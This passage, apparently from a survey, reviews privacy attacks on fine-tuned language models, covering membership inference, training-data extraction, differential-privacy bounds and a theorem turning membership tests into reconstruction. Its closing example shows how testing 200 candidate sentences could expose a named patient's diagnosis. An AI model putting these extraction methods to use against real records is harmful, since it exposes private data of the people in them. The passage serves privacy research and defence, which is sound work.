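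A simpler attack that used the public Pythia model as its reference gives clearer evidence. At an epsilon of 8, its average AUC was 0.55 on the four data sets from the Pile and 0.51 on the other two. At an epsilon of 0.1, its AUC was close to chance on all six. Similarity to public data seems to increase leakage at moderate values of epsilon, but the effect in this test was small.

Leakage also depended on the fine-tuning method. At an epsilon of 8, on data from the Pile, the strong attack had an average AUC of 0.80 when training changed all the weights and 0.71 with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Two models with the same epsilon can therefore leak different amounts. After private fine-tuning, the model could still recite most of the pretraining passages it could recite before. With three of the four methods, it could usually recite more than 460 of the passages in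 the test, and with the fourth, about 430.

### A low membership risk and a string that still appears

Since differential privacy limits membership inference, one might expect it to limit training data extraction equally well. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, argue that neither kind of risk limits the other. Membership inference depends on how much a record changes the probability of an output, while extraction depends on how high that probability is. They start from a known limit. If someone could guess a text with probability $p_0$ without access to the model, an attacker with access can recover it with probability at most

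$$p_1 \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p_0} + \delta$$

At an epsilon of 2 and a negligible $\delta$, a random nine-digit number with a $p_0$ of one in a billion remains practically impossible to recover, with a chance of about seven in a billion. But a stock phrase with a $p_0$ of 50% may appear 88% of the time. Conversely, if training on a record raises the probability of a sentence from one in a trillion to one in a million, hardly anyone will see the model produce it, but an attacker who can see token probabilities can easily recognize the record.

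The formal proof compares the maximum that the guarantee allows for each risk, so it doesn't show how often the two risks diverge in practice. Experiments suggest they often do. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails, attacks that used only the model's loss tended to pick out the most extractable passages, but attacks that corrected for how predictable a passage was did so much less. This may help explain why Hayes and colleagues, who compared models trained with and without each page, found no correlation between the two risks. Noor and colleagues found that strong membership signals didn't reliably identify which addresses and numbers a model would reveal.

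Liu and colleagues propose measuring extraction by the number of attempts it takes, as cryptographers measure password strength. A model passes at level $b$ if even the best attacker needs at least $2^b$ attempts on average to obtain any protected sequence of a given length. To estimate $b$, they look up the rank of each correct token among the model's choices. Suppose a secret has ten tokens, and the model ranks the correct token first at seven positions and second at the other three. An attacker who could make the model choose evenly between its top two tokens at exactly those three positions would succeed in one attempt out of eight, so $b$ is 3. The measure is deliberately pessimistic, because real attackers don't know which positions to change.

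ParaPO does well by this measure. An attacker with $2^{32}$ attempts could extract about 20% of the tested book sequences from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.4% from Tulu, its instruction-tuned version, after ParaPO. Differentially private training also made extraction harder in the Enron experiment, but lowering epsilon further helped little, especially for sequences of only ten tokens.

Liu and colleagues treat this as a gap in what differential privacy protects. But some passages that weren't in GPT-2's training data were also easy to extract, because they were predictable. Such output isn't information leakage, though a publisher might object to it.

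Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani showed in September 2026 that a system can output a memorized string while revealing almost nothing about membership. Their method protects a model's outputs instead of its weights. They trained 128 versions of GPT-2, each on a different half of the private records, and picked one at random as the real one. For each token, all the versions vote, and the system adds noise to the real version's vote according to how much the versions disagree. The attacker tries to work out which records the real version trained on.

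In the test, the researchers forced every version whose half included a certain record to vote for a planted token. Without noise, the output almost always revealed whether the real version had trained on the record. With enough noise, the attacker could no longer tell. But because the votes were evenly split, the noise effectively picked the winner at random, and the system still produced the planted token about half the time in either case.

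This result depends on the guarantee hiding only which half of the records the real version used, not whether the record was in the collection at all. If the record had been missing, no version would have been forced to vote for the token, so by the leave-one-out comparison the system did leak it. DP-SGD with a small epsilon would have ruled this out for a secret that nobody could guess. The memorization was also artificial. In a separate trial, 4,096 repetitions in ordinary training didn't make a planted token the model's first choice.

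### From recognizing records to reconstructing them

An attacker who can reconstruct a record from a model has also shown that the record was in the training data. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, November 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a good enough membership test can also be used to reconstruct records. This direction seems much harder, because a membership attack needs a candidate record to test.

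Their attacker has a finite list of candidates, from which the $n$ training records are drawn at random. The attacker tests every candidate and keeps those that the test flags. The list has $n^2/\delta$ entries, where $\delta$ now stands for the risk of failure, so the training data rarely contain the same entry twice. The probability that the test wrongly flags an unused candidate must be no more than about $\delta^2/n^2$. If the test detects a share $q$ of the training records on average, the attacker recovers about $qn$ of them and, with probability close to 1, no unused candidates.

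For 1,000 records and a 1% risk of failure, the list has 100 million candidates, and the false positive rate has to be around one in ten billion. A test that detects a fifth of the training records would then recover about 200 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the strictest rate used in most studies of language models, the test would wrongly flag about 100,000 candidates on the same list.

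The theorem applies to any training method, but the attacker designs the data distribution, and the test has to perform this well on that distribution. Levi and Dagan also give a faster version for lists too long to search, in which the attacker generates one candidate for each of many categories. They apply it to the simple problem of estimating an average. They prove that if a method is accurate on every distribution with close to the minimum amount of data, then on some distribution an attacker can reconstruct a constant fraction of its training records. The proof requires data with far more dimensions than there are records, and it doesn't cover language models.

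It is unrealistic to assume that an attacker has a list of candidates for free text, since nobody can list every note a doctor might write, but the assumption is much more realistic for a short secret in a known form. Someone who knows that a clinic's notes contain the sentence "Maria Lopez was treated for", followed by one of 200 illnesses, can write out all 200 versions and test each. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test would flag at least one wrong illness only about a fifth of the time, so a membership test of ordinary quality could be enough to reveal the diagnosis.
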